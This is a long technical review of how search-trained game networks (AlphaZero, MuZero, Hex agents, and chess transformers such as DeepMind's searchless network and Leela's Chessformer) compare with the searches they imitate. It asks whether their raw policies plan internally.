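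The example is simpler than a real search because it fixes the values. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) gives a one-player game in which the values change. Going left ends the game with a reward of 1, and going right leads to a second choice, between rewards of −3 and 2. Choosing at random there yields −0.5 on average, so going right looks worse than going left. The paper's variant of the search, run with 1,003 simulations and no initial preference, finds that the player should almost always choose 2. This raises the value of going right to about 1.98, and the search gives that move a probability of 98.4%. A network that learns this probability has a policy that depends on a choice one step later, whether or not it represents that choice.

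### Why imitating the search improves the policy

Policy iteration, an older reinforcement learning method, alternates between estimating how well a policy does and using those estimates to change the policy so that it chooses better actions. Silver and colleagues present their loop as an approximate version of policy iteration, in which the search improves the policy and training "projects" the improved policy back into the network.

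Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed the same idea, which they called Expert Iteration, in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. Their expert is a slow, strong tree search, and their apprentice is a fast, weaker network. The apprentice plays games to generate positions, the expert searches some of them, and a new apprentice trains on the search results. The new apprentice then guides the search, which makes the expert stronger. Progress in each round depends on how much the search improves on the network that guides it and how much of that improvement the next network learns.

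They tested this on Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of a board. They first trained networks to imitate a plain MCTS that used 10,000 simulations per move and no network. One network learned only which move the search had chosen, and another learned the full distribution of visits. Both predicted the chosen move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the one that learned the visits was about 50 Elo points stronger. Visit counts, unlike the chosen move alone, indicate how much a mistake matters. Choosing the wrong move makes little difference if the search divides its visits 51 to 49, but it may lose the game if the split is 99 to 1.

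After further training, the better network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated, so a raw policy had matched the search on this small board. When Anthony and colleagues used the network to guide the search, the combination won 97% of its games against the plain search, whereas doubling the plain search's simulations gave a win rate of only 56%. As the full loop continued, later networks playing without search comfortably beat earlier versions of the search.

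Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, explain mathematically what the visit counts approximate. For a position with K moves and N simulations, they consider the probability distribution y over the moves that maximises

Σ_a y(a) Q(a) − λ Σ_a P(a) log(P(a)/y(a)), where λ = c√N / (K + N).

The first sum is the search's estimate of the expected value of a move drawn from y. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the penalty that "regularized" refers to. It is zero if y equals the prior P and grows as y moves away from P. The weight λ shrinks as simulations accumulate, so y stays close to P after a short search and depends more on the search's value estimates after a long one.

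The solution is y(a) = λP(a)/(α − Q(a)), with α chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the worked example, λ is 10/102, or about 0.098, and α is about 0.523. The solution is therefore 0.098 × 0.8/0.523 = 0.15 for A and 0.098 × 0.2/0.023 = 0.85 for B, which matches the visit shares. With 10 simulations the exact solution would be 36% for A and 64% for B, and with 10,000 it would be 1.6% and 98.4%. Frankston and Howard point out that the solution is essentially the distribution at which all moves have the same selection score. In the table, both scores end up close to 0.523. Each simulation goes to the move with the higher score and lowers that move's bonus, which keeps the scores close together.

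The formula also implies that the target improves on the original policy, or at least matches it, in expected value. Setting y equal to P incurs no penalty and gives an expected value of Σ P(a)Q(a). The best y must score at least that high after its penalty is subtracted, so its expected value can't be lower. In the example, the original policy has an expected value of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the search policy has 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425.

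This guarantee holds only for the values the search found. If the value estimates had wrongly favoured the worse move, the same arithmetic would have trained the network toward it. Game results normally correct such errors over time, but Braun, who built an AlphaZero-style chess system, describes a case where they did not. An earlier version of the system searched less in the late part of very long games and left those positions out of training, so that noisy endgame positions would not dominate the data. As a result, the network became bad at finishing won games, more games reached the length limit, and the system used unreliable value estimates in place of their missing results. Training on these estimates made the network even worse at finishing games, and at the worst point between 27% and 32% of games reached the limit.

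Short searches also produce poor training targets. Grill and colleagues trained agents on the video game Ms. Pac-Man, which has up to 18 actions, so 5 simulations per decision left most actions unvisited. Replacing the visit counts with the exact solution improved learning considerably at that budget, but by about 24 simulations the two methods performed similarly.

### How strong the network is without the search

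Silver and colleagues also entered AlphaGo Zero's network in a tournament without search, where it always chose the move with the highest probability. This raw policy had an Elo rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the same network with search. AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, was rated 3,144, and AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, was rated 3,739. AlphaGo Master, which won 60 online games in a row against top professionals, was rated 4,858.

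Without search, the raw policy is therefore roughly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which ran a search on 176 graphics processors. By the Elo formula, the raw policy should score about 37% against AlphaGo Fan and 2% against AlphaGo Lee. The blog post *truth from zero* (2017) puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 Elo points above the best human players, which would leave the raw policy up to about 600 points below them. These comparisons with people are indirect because the raw policy's rating comes from games against programs, although the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol helped to anchor the scale.

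The full program is rated 2,130 points above the raw policy. Taken literally, this gap means that the raw policy would win about one game in 210,000. No tournament could measure odds that long, so the rating system infers them from results against players rated between the two. The gap also overstates how poorly the network imitates its training searches. The search had five seconds per move in the tournament, but the searches that supplied the training targets took about 0.4 seconds each. Some of the gap therefore comes from the extra search time, and only the rest comes from what the network failed to learn from the training searches.

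The most direct measurement of what search adds to AlphaZero comes from a chess tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, in which 400 simulations per move raised the raw policy's rating by 693 points. They also tested a player that looked one move ahead and used only the value output. It was rated 1,992, about 200 points above the raw policy. The difference was greater on chess puzzles, which count as solved only if the player finds every move. The raw policy solved 56.1%, the value player 82.0% and the searching program 95.6%. The value output therefore contains tactical information that is missing from the policy output, at least when it is used to evaluate positions one move ahead.

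Braun measured a new system at several search budgets. Its small network has 6.3 million weights and cost $43.20 in computer rental to train. The table compares it with the older programs. Each system's ratings come from a different pool of opponents, so only differences within a row are meaningful.

| System and game | Search per move | Raw policy | With search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go (Silver and colleagues) | 5 seconds | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
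| AlphaZero, chess (Ruoss and colleagues) | 400 simulations | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 |
| New chess system (Braun) | 100 simulations | 1,658 | 2,456 | 798 |
| New chess system (Braun) | 1,000 simulations | 1,658 | 2,925 | 1,267 |
| New chess system (Braun) | 100,000 simulations | 1,658 | 3,251 | 1,593 |

The first 100 simulations provide half of the total gain in Braun's system, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 adds only 137 points. The network trained on searches of 300 to 600 simulations, whose strength should lie between the ratings for 100 and 1,000. Its raw policy is therefore roughly 800 to 1,270 points weaker than those searches. The Hex network, by contrast, matched its teacher, but that teacher was a fixed search without a network, whereas the teacher in Braun's system improves whenever the network does.

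AlphaZero's training doesn't require the raw policy to play well alone, because the program always chooses its moves with search. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) tested AlphaZero on a solved game that ends in a draw with best play. With search, the program quickly learned to play well, but its results dropped considerably when it played from the policy network alone. The thesis concludes that AlphaZero learns a policy just good enough for the search to work with. That may be right, but the test exaggerates the policy's weakness because it sampled moves from the network's probabilities. If a network gives the correct move 95% probability each time, sampling would produce at least one mistake in about 19% of four-move games, while always choosing the most probable move would produce none. Raw policies can become strong at chess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing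 Neural Network* (2024) cites a bot that reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess using only Leela's policy network.

### The search's answer without its steps

The loss compares the network's output with the final visit shares and the result of the game, but does not include the search tree. In Go, a search of 1,600 simulations is reduced to 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing, and Anthony and colleagues note that such a summary takes up less than a kilobyte. If the search rejected the capture because of Black's trapping reply, the policy target gives the capture a low probability but does not record the reply. A network that recognises a dangerous pattern around the queen and a network that works out the trap have the same loss if they output the same probabilities and value, so the training target does not directly favour either.

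Training could still favour the second network indirectly if positions are varied enough to reward working out moves during play, as in Hubinger and colleagues' toy model. Depth is also less of an obstacle than Garfinkel's figure of eight layers suggested, because the larger AlphaGo Zero network has 79 layers in its main body and two more before the policy output. This greatly weakens his objection for this network, but it is not evidence that the network looks ahead.

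Ladders, forced sequences of captures that may stretch across the whole board, are among the first things people learn in Go, so Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero learned to handle them late in training. A person can read a ladder by following it one forced move at a time. If such long calculations were hard for the network to do internally, we would expect it to learn ladders late. But the observation concerns the whole program, including its search, so it is only weak evidence about the raw policy.

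Evidence also suggests that the network does not always choose moves by the value it assigns to them. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero on noughts and crosses, where they could compare its value estimate for every legal position with the true value. The program played optimally with search, but many of its value estimates were badly wrong, especially in positions it had rarely or never seen in training. In some positions the policy preferred the winning move while the value output predicted a loss. The loss function permits this because it has separate terms for the policy and the value, and no term that makes them agree.

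In those positions, the network can't have used its final value estimate to find the winning move. It may have compared the moves' consequences by some other internal means, or it may have learned which square to fill. Grupen and colleagues reduced the contradictions by up to 76% with a method that sometimes used the value estimates to choose training moves, and also trained on rotated and mirrored positions where those estimates were inconsistent. But agreement between the two outputs would not show that one causes the other, since both could depend on the same features of the board.

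Small changes to the loss can change how a later probe's results should be interpreted. Braun added an output that predicts the search probabilities for the next position in the game, because the extra task might help the network learn useful features. If a probe found the opponent's likely reply in this network's activations, it might only be detecting what the network was trained to predict. AlphaZero's loss has no such term, so if researchers found future moves represented in a network trained on that loss alone, the network would have learned to represent them without being directly trained to predict them.

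## Hex and MuZero experiments: how far training can replace search

AlphaGo Zero's raw policy, which plays without search, is 2,130 rating points weaker than the full program. A larger network and more training could make up some of the difference, but would require more training compute. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much more in Hex, and is presumably the evidence that a commenter raised in the exchange between Carlsmith and Garfinkel.

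### The exchange rate in Hex

Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved about 2,800 snapshots during training. Experiments on boards this small need little compute, and an existing program, MoHex, can play perfectly on them. Jones had the agents play one another, calculated Elo ratings from the results and used MoHex's perfect play as the fixed point of the scale. By the Elo formula, an agent rated 500 points below perfect play should score about 5% against it.

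Each tenfold increase in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, added a similar number of points to playing strength. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that this number was the same for every board size. Larger boards needed more compute to reach the same level. Neumann and Gros later found similar scaling in the board games Connect Four and Pentago.

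Jones measured the trade between training and search only on the 9×9 board, with searches of 1 to 512 nodes at play time. A node is one position in the search tree. At equal strength, an agent with 10 times the training compute needed only about a fifteenth of the search compute. Since 15 is about 10^1.18, the relation between training compute T and search compute S for two equally strong agents is

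S₂ = S₁ × (T₂/T₁)^(−1.18).

According to *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reanalysed some of the data, one of Jones's networks uses about 4.12 million operations per node. Suppose an agent with this network searches 150 nodes per move, which takes 618 million operations. With 10 times the training compute, an equally strong agent needs about 41 million operations per move. That is enough for 10 nodes if its network is the same size, but for only two or three if the developer used some of the extra compute to train a larger network that needs four times as many operations per node. Training can't reduce the search below one node, because an agent has to run its network at least once to move. With a network of the same size, reaching that limit would take about 71 times the original training compute.

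Increasing training tenfold costs a very different amount from increasing search fifteenfold. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), which still quotes Jones's figures, gives the example of a developer who has spent £1 million on training and £1 on running the system once. For a single run, paying £15 for more search is better than paying £10 million for more training. If the developer needs the stronger system many times, however, the extra £9 million saves £14 per run and pays for itself after about 643,000 runs.

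According to Jones, the difference arises because search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise. Hubinger and colleagues draw the same distinction in their toy model.

The figure of 15 is also an average over agents of different strengths. Epoch AI's *trading off compute in training and inference* repeated and extended the Hex experiments. Among weak agents, 10 times the training compute replaced about 40 times the search. Among strong agents, it replaced only about 5 times the search, a rate calculated from 40 times the training compute replacing 13 times the search. Larger networks alone could not get closer than about 500 points to perfect play, and beyond that level only more search helped. This may reflect how these networks were sized and trained more than any limit on networks in general, but it is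 still a reason not to extend Jones's rate to perfect play.

### Chess results from 2026

Newer chess experiments suggest that how far training can replace search also depends on how a developer uses the extra training compute. Braun's chess network, described in the previous section, reached a plateau, and Braun expects more training of the same kind to add only tens of points. Extra search still added more than that at the largest budget tested, so training that network for longer would be a poor substitute for search. In Jones's experiments, which compared networks of many sizes, extra training compute could also go into a larger network.

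Braun also tested the reverse, using more search to compensate for a smaller network. One network learned from the search results of a network 13 times its size. It was 291 points weaker when both used 64 searches per move. When the smaller network used 850 searches and the larger one 64, they did the same amount of arithmetic per move and played about equally well. But maintaining the search tree also takes time, so the smaller network could complete only 186 searches in the time the larger one needed for 64, and with 186 it was still 166 points weaker.

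Extra search was worth less at larger budgets. A similar small network reached a rating of 2,873 with 100,000 searches per move, slightly below the full-sized network's 2,925 with 1,000 searches. Braun varied network size, not total training compute, so these results do not directly test Jones's figure, but they show that an exchange rate measured with a few dozen searches can be badly wrong with thousands.

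### Which uses of search matter in MuZero

All of Jones's agents trained with search, so the Hex study can't show which part of the training depended on it. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues investigated this in MuZero, which searches with a learned model instead of the rules. They used eight tasks: the video games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a simplified Pacman game called Minipacman, Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and three simulated control tasks, including Acrobot, where the agent has to swing a double pendulum upright.

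MuZero uses search to choose actions during training, to produce the targets that its policy network imitates, and to choose actions at test time. Hamrick and colleagues trained versions without one or more of these uses. They replaced search with a one-step lookahead when producing targets, and with the policy network alone when choosing actions. The table gives scores on a scale where 0 is an untrained policy and 100 is the full system.

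| Where the agent uses full search | Median of eight tasks | Sokoban | 9×9 Go | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training targets only | 68.5 | 69.4 | 48.8 | −0.1 |
| Choosing actions in training only | 66.7 | 0.0 | 34.5 | 27.7 |
| Both of these, with the raw policy at test time | 90.3 | 88.1 | 55.5 | 32.6 |
| Both of these and at test time | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

An agent with none of the three had a median score of 46.7. Most of the benefit of search therefore came during training, and it remained when the raw policy acted without search. In Alver and Precup's terms, background planning contributed more than decision-time planning.

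The medians hide large differences between tasks. In Sokoban, experience from a searching agent was useless unless the network also learned from search targets. In Acrobot, where rewards are rare, search targets were useless when the raw policy chose the actions. A poor model was part of the problem, because the agent trained this way obtained some reward once Hamrick and colleagues also trained the model to predict the agent's observations.

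The normalised scores also understate the benefit of search at test time. In Sokoban, search raised the share of solved puzzles from 85% to 97%, eliminating four fifths of the failures. In Go, it raised the win rate against the program Pachi from 40% to 72%, a difference of about 235 Elo points.

When Hamrick and colleagues limited the search trees used in training to two steps, the raw policy still performed reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go. A network can learn about more distant consequences from a two-step search because the search ends in a value estimate, which already reflects what tends to happen later. Each round of training can then carry that information back to slightly earlier states. Deeper trees improved the policy in Go, Sokoban, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman but made it worse in Minipacman. If a network trained on two-step searches represented moves five steps ahead, it could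 not have copied them from any single search tree.

Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, removed search from training altogether. Their network outputs a policy π and a predicted value Q for every move, and the policy trains toward

π′(a) ∝ exp((Q(a) + β log π(a)) / (α + β)).

β keeps the new policy close to the old one, and α keeps some probability on alternative moves. Like AlphaZero's visit counts, the formula gives a training target for the policy, but its values come from one forward pass instead of a tree search. In the two-move example from the previous section, where the network preferred the worse move by 80% to 20%, setting α to 0.1 and β to 0.4 gives a target of about 53% to 47%.

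On 9×9 Go, Hex, Othello and small versions of chess and shogi, Ota and colleagues' agents learned up to four times as efficiently as existing methods. The low score of the MuZero version without full search may therefore be due as much to its learning algorithm as to the lack of full search. The agents still became stronger when allowed to search at test time. On these small boards, at least, a network can learn to play well without a search to imitate, so a strong raw policy is not by itself a sign that training distilled a planner.

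### Extra search and unfamiliar mazes

More search at play time made Jones's agents stronger, but it often failed to help MuZero. Hamrick and colleagues gave trained agents up to 625 simulations per action, although most had trained with 50 or fewer. Scores rose slightly in Sokoban and Acrobot and fell in Minipacman. Across the seven tasks in this test, which left out Go, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the usual number of simulations. One likely reason is that errors in the learned model accumulate over long imagined sequences, a problem that a Hex program avoids by applying the exact rules.

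Even when the agents searched with the real simulator, which is a perfect model, they typically gained only about 2 points. The score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled, but the simulator also gave the agent information it normally lacks, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

Performance collapsed when MCTS was replaced with a breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the policy. In Sokoban, trying each action once and taking the one with the highest value worked much worse than following the raw policy. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value estimates are unreliable for actions the policy rarely takes. AlphaZero's chess network, by contrast, played better when it chose moves by value than by policy in the tournament by Ruoss and colleagues. Whether a policy and a value estimate contain the same knowledge evidently varies between systems.

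To test planning in unfamiliar situations, Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned model improved performance very slightly up to 125 simulations, but performance fell sharply beyond that. Searching with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but agents trained directly on the new mazes still performed far better.

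This makes it harder to test for planning by using unfamiliar situations. Carlsmith counts MuZero as a planner, but it adapted poorly here because it evaluated possible futures using a value estimate and a policy trained on too few mazes. If a raw policy fails in an unfamiliar position, either poor evaluation or a lack of look-ahead could be the cause.

### Equal strength and different mistakes

If a raw policy and a searching program with a smaller network have the same rating in Hex, training and search are substitutes in terms of playing strength, and Jones's rate tells us approximately how much of one replaces a given amount of the other. Equal ratings don't show whether the raw policy's larger network looks ahead internally, since better rules of thumb could make it just as strong.

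A searching program and a raw policy with equal ratings can still make different mistakes. If each misplays 100 out of 1,000 test positions, the two sets of mistakes could be identical or have nothing in common. The searching program might miss a winning sequence that lies just beyond its tree, while the raw policy might misjudge an unusual position that a very short search would resolve. Comparing their moves position by position could reveal these differences, which ratings do not measure.

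*Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (Goh, Yang and Luan, 2026) compared the planner in an agent called TD-MPC2 with a small network trained to imitate its actions, using 103 simulated robot-control tasks. The planner samples 512 short sequences of actions at a time, predicts their results with a learned model and refines the best ones. The imitator was roughly 65 times faster. On Meta-World, a set of object-handling tasks, it succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 84% for the planner. On ManiSkill2, another set of robot-handling tasks, it succeeded only 19% of the time, compared with 65% for the planner.

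Goh and colleagues then added sensor noise, sudden pushes and changes in gravity. On Meta-World the imitator lost more, falling to 47% while the planner fell to 51%, but the margins of error are about 10 points each. On DMControl, a set of movement and manipulation tasks, the imitator lost 35% of its score and the planner 25%. These percentages overstate the difference, because the imitator started from a lower score and the absolute gap grew only from 197 points to 211.

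Better evidence comes from a system that normally follows the imitator but switches to the planner when the current state looks unlike those the imitator usually encounters. On undisturbed DMControl tasks, it planned on 18% of steps and scored 785, compared with 623 for the imitator alone and 820 for constant planning. Planning on every fifth step regardless of the state scored 743. Much of the imitator's shortfall on these tasks therefore came from unfamiliar states. But a fixed schedule did at least as well as switching by state on Meta-World and on MyoSuite, a set of tasks with simulated muscles.

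## Chess transformers that play without search

Goh and colleagues' imitator matched its planner on some robot tasks but fell far short on others. Chess allows the same experiment on a much larger scale because a program like Stockfish can supply billions of examples to imitate. Ruoss and colleagues released their study in February 2024 as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* and later retitled it *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. A transformer is a network that uses an operation called attention to let each part of the input, such as a square of the board, draw information from every other part.

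Ruoss and colleagues trained their networks by supervised learning rather than by having them play games. In supervised learning, a network receives examples with the correct answers and adjusts its weights to reproduce those answers. Stockfish supplied all the answers.

### Three ways to learn from Stockfish

The examples came from about 530 million different positions in 10 million games that people had played on Lichess. Stockfish scores a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and Ruoss and colleagues converted the scores to a chance of winning with the formula

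win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns)).

By this formula, a player one pawn ahead has a 59% chance of winning, and a player three pawns ahead has a 75% chance. Every forced checkmate counts as 100%, however many moves it takes.

Ruoss and colleagues compared three things a network could learn to predict. An action-value network takes a position and a move, and predicts the chance of winning after that move. To play, a program runs it once for each legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and picks the move with the highest prediction. A state-value network takes only a position, so the program has to look one move ahead, as it does when it plays from Leela's value output. A behavioural-cloning network predicts Stockfish's preferred move. It is the only one of the three that works as a policy network, choosing each move it plays in a single forward pass.

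In the queen example from the first section, the action-value labels would be 10% for the capture and 50% for the retreat. The state-value label would be 50%, and the cloning label would be "retreat", which doesn't show how bad the capture is. With small networks of 9 million weights, the action-value version solved 83.3% of puzzles, the state-value version 77.5% and the cloning version 65.7%. Ruoss and colleagues attribute much of this difference to the amount of data, since each position yields about 30 action-value examples but only one state-value or cloning example. A comparison with equal amounts of data largely confirmed this.

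An action-value network with 270 million weights reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans. In blitz, each player has only a few minutes for the whole game.

### The gap between student and teacher

The largest network solved 95.4% of the puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish at the time limit used for the labels. The difference was larger in full games, where the network was rated 2299 and Stockfish 2711. By the Elo formula, the network should score between 8 and 9 points in 100 games against Stockfish. Increasing the network from 9 million to 136 million weights added 234 Elo points, but doubling that size added only 40. Ruoss and colleagues think it is unclear whether larger networks of the same kind would match Stockfish.

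They also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of weights fixed. If the network searches internally, extra layers should help. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. Eight layers, which Garfinkel thought far too few for meaningful planning, gave nearly all of the benefit. But depth also helps networks on many tasks that involve no search, and the dip at 4 layers suggests that results from single training runs are noisy.

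Two weaknesses come from how Ruoss and colleagues set up the task. First, the input describes only the current position. A chess game can end in a draw if the same position occurs three times, and the network cannot predict this without the earlier positions. The program that runs it therefore checks whether a move would produce a position for the third time and, if so, resets that move's winning chance to 50%. This does not help if the opponent can force the repetition a few moves later.

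The second weakness appears in positions that are already won. In one game, a smaller version of the network could have forced checkmate in three moves but chose a line that took five, because both had the highest possible value. At its next turn it might switch to another winning line, delaying the win until it makes a mistake or the game is drawn. To prevent this, the program consults Stockfish when the five best moves all have predicted winning chances above 99%. If Stockfish also evaluates all five as winning, the program plays the one Stockfish ranks highest.

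Goldberg (2024), in *Grand-master Level Chess without Search*, argues that this weakness rules out real grandmaster play. With two rooks against a lone king, almost every move keeps the win, so a network with no notion of a plan could shuffle its rooks forever. One commenter replied that competent play does not require explicit planning, and that a short program without loops could deliver the two-rook checkmate by following fixed rules. The commenter is right about that checkmate, so finishing a won game efficiently would be poor evidence of planning. Failing to finish also does not show that a network cannot look ahead, because the training labels did not favor a quick mate over a slow one.

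### What "without search" leaves out

Goldberg's main objection concerns the word "search", since the network does not search when it plays but its training involved a great deal of searching. Goldberg estimates that Stockfish can examine about 250,000 positions in 50 milliseconds, so the labels for a single board with 30 legal moves would summarise about 7.5 million positions. A person who learned chess only by watching games would get nothing comparable, so Goldberg concludes that the result is weak evidence about what networks can learn from observation alone. Ruoss and colleagues never claimed otherwise, and their second title shows that they see the network as a product of planning.

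Goldberg also points out that using Stockfish to choose among winning moves reintroduces search. This is a fair criticism of the claim that the full program plays without search, though it affects only positions in which the game is practically decided. The criticism is weaker against the puzzle results, because a puzzle usually has only one good move and the network has to find it by its predictions.

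"Without search" describes the program around the network. The playing results can't rule out something like a search inside the network. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* reports tactical calculations inside one of Leela's networks, and the next section examines evidence of this kind.

### Leela's raw policy against DeepMind's network

Leela Chess Zero's developers had been training strong networks for years, and they responded to DeepMind's paper within weeks. In *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024), they tested their networks on 1,000 difficult Lichess puzzles, rated between 2200 and 2800. The newest Leela network solved more puzzles with a single forward pass per move than DeepMind's largest network did with one pass for every legal move. The comparison was rough because the developers took DeepMind's results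 from a chart in its paper and used a special "optimistic" version of Leela's policy output.

Later that year, *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reported a tournament-style comparison between its network, Chessformer, and DeepMind's. Chessformer was rated 2347 when it played from its policy output, against 2299 for DeepMind's network, and used about a thirtieth of the computation per move. Monroe and colleagues presented a stronger version in 2026. The table shows their results.

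| Network | How it chooses a move | Elo rating | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela's Chessformer, 191 million weights | Policy, one pass | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| Leela's Chessformer, 191 million weights | Best value after one move | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 billion |
| DeepMind's network, 270 million weights | Best value over all legal moves | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 billion |
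| Older Leela network, 195 million weights | Policy, one pass | 2096 | 82.1% | 12.5 billion |
| Older Leela network, 195 million weights | Best value after one move | 2168 | 92.5% | 249 billion |

Leela's raw policy should therefore score about 61% against DeepMind's network while using 56 times less computation. Most of that reduction comes from running Leela's network once per move, whereas DeepMind's runs once for each legal move, of which Monroe and colleagues assume there are about 20. A single pass through Leela's network uses only about 2.8 times less computation than a pass through DeepMind's.

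Much of Chessformer's improvement over earlier networks comes from a design that suits the geometry of chess. DeepMind's transformer reads the board as a line of text, and its position encoding weakens the connection between squares that are far apart in that line. Opposite corners are the furthest apart, yet a bishop can move between them in one turn. Chessformer uses the whole position to compute an extra attention score from each square to every other, and adds it to the ordinary score. In a test with small networks, this gained 83 Elo points over a basic position encoding. Chessformer also receives the seven previous positions, which give it some of the game history that DeepMind's transformer lacks.

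Chessformer also learned to play without search from data generated by search. Monroe and colleagues trained it on stored games that an earlier Leela network of about 100 million weights had played against itself, searching 600 positions before each move. Whether the network guiding this teacher's search was a transformer or an older design made little difference, so Monroe and colleagues concluded that the teacher's strength matters far more than its network's design.

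The new network also raised Leela's rating by more than 100 points when used with search, and Leela later beat Stockfish in the final of a 32-engine knockout tournament.

In some positions, the raw network does better than a search. Monroe and Chalmers describe one in which Leela was apparently lost but could build a fortress, a defensive formation that the opponent cannot break down. Their network gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and put the chance of a draw at 76%. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still evaluated the position as easily winning for its own side. Its evaluation changed only after more than 100 further moves. No search can follow a fortress to its end, because nothing decisive ever happens, but a network can learn to recognise fortresses and so judge the outcome correctly without calculating the moves in between.

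The same network also found every move of a famous attack by the grandmaster Nigel Short, who walked his king up a crowded board to help deliver checkmate. Monroe and Chalmers describe this as long-term planning. The network had trained on games played by computers, so it probably had not memorised Short's moves. But it chose each king move in a separate forward pass, and may have chosen each on its own merits rather than as part of a longer plan.

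### Training beyond the imitation of search

A network trained to imitate a search learns a slightly different task from playing well without one. Miłosz and colleagues identify two mismatches. The search's visit counts are only a rough guide to which move gives the network the best chance when it must play the rest of the game without search. The training positions also come from games between searching players, and a weaker raw policy reaches different positions in its own games.

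In August 2026 they addressed both by letting Leela's released Chessformer play against itself without any tree search. After each move, the network evaluates the new position, and training compares this with its evaluation of the old one. If v is the expected score for the player to move, counting a draw as half, the advantage of a move is

A = (1 − v(after)) − v(before).

Suppose the network initially gives White an expected score of 0.5 in the queen example. White captures the pawn, and the network now gives Black, who is about to move, a score of 0.9. The capture then has an advantage of (1 − 0.9) − 0.5 = −0.4, so training makes the capture less likely. The value output can therefore correct the policy output, provided that the value output already reflects the trap.

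Such training can easily go wrong, because a move that the policy stops playing can't earn a reward and so never returns. The usual remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards the network for spreading its probability across all moves, including terrible ones. Miłosz and colleagues replace it with what they call prior-directed exploration. They penalise the new policy π for dropping moves that the original policy P considered promising, by adding a multiple of

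Σ_a P(a) log(P(a)/π(a))

to the loss. This is the same form of divergence that Grill and colleagues found implicit in AlphaZero's visit counts. Suppose the original policy gives the capture 60%, the retreat 35% and a third move 5%, and the new policy moves almost all of the retreat's share to the capture, leaving the retreat with 1%. The penalty is then 0.97, and it would grow without limit as the retreat's probability approached zero. With P and π exchanged, as in the more common version of this penalty, it would be only 0.39 and could never exceed 0.44, so the network could abandon the retreat at little cost.

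The gains were small. After 2,000 training steps, accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and accuracy on forced mates in four rose from 77% to 81%. The largest gain in playing strength was 17 ± 8 Elo points, and Miłosz and colleagues warn that choosing the best of many runs inflates this figure. The more common penalty did equally well on playing strength.

Their comparison also shows that puzzle results can be a poor predictor of playing strength. When they trained the same network directly on puzzle solutions, it solved 96.8% of new puzzles but lost 258 Elo points. Similarly, in the results of Ruoss and colleagues, an older Leela policy had almost the same rating as DeepMind's largest network but solved 88.6% of puzzles instead of 95.4%. A network that solves tactical puzzles well may still play ordinary positions badly, so testing for planning only on puzzles covers a small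 part of what the network does.

Miłosz and colleagues then looked at which mistakes the self-play training had corrected. The original network had ranked the right move second in 71% of the positions where it chose wrongly. Training with the new penalty corrected 29% of these mistakes, but none of the 186 mistakes where the right move ranked sixth or lower, and none of the 390 where it had a probability below 5%. The training seems to have adjusted close decisions more than it taught the network to calculate further ahead.

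### Memorised positions and unfamiliar boards

The simplest explanation of strong play without search is that the network has memorized the answers. DeepMind's training data contains 530 million positions, about one in 2 × 10^34 of the estimated 10^43 legal chess positions cited in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026). That ratio alone is only weak evidence against memorization, since real games reach only a tiny and repetitive part of the total. In ordinary test games, 14.7% of positions also appeared in the training set, mostly from the openings.

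The puzzles are better evidence against exact memorization, because almost none started from a position in the training data. The network could still rely on memorized patterns that recur in new positions. Testing this requires positions where familiar patterns are rare or misleading.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) built such boards in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a network of 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's preferred move, after removing about 2.5 million positions in which a player had, for example, three queens or two bishops on squares of the same colour. These positions are legal but arise only after a pawn reaches the far side of the board and is promoted. The network chose from all 1,968 moves that can occur in chess, including those illegal in the current position. DeepMind's largest network was not tested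 on whether it could avoid illegal moves, because its program offers it only legal ones.

| Type of board | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
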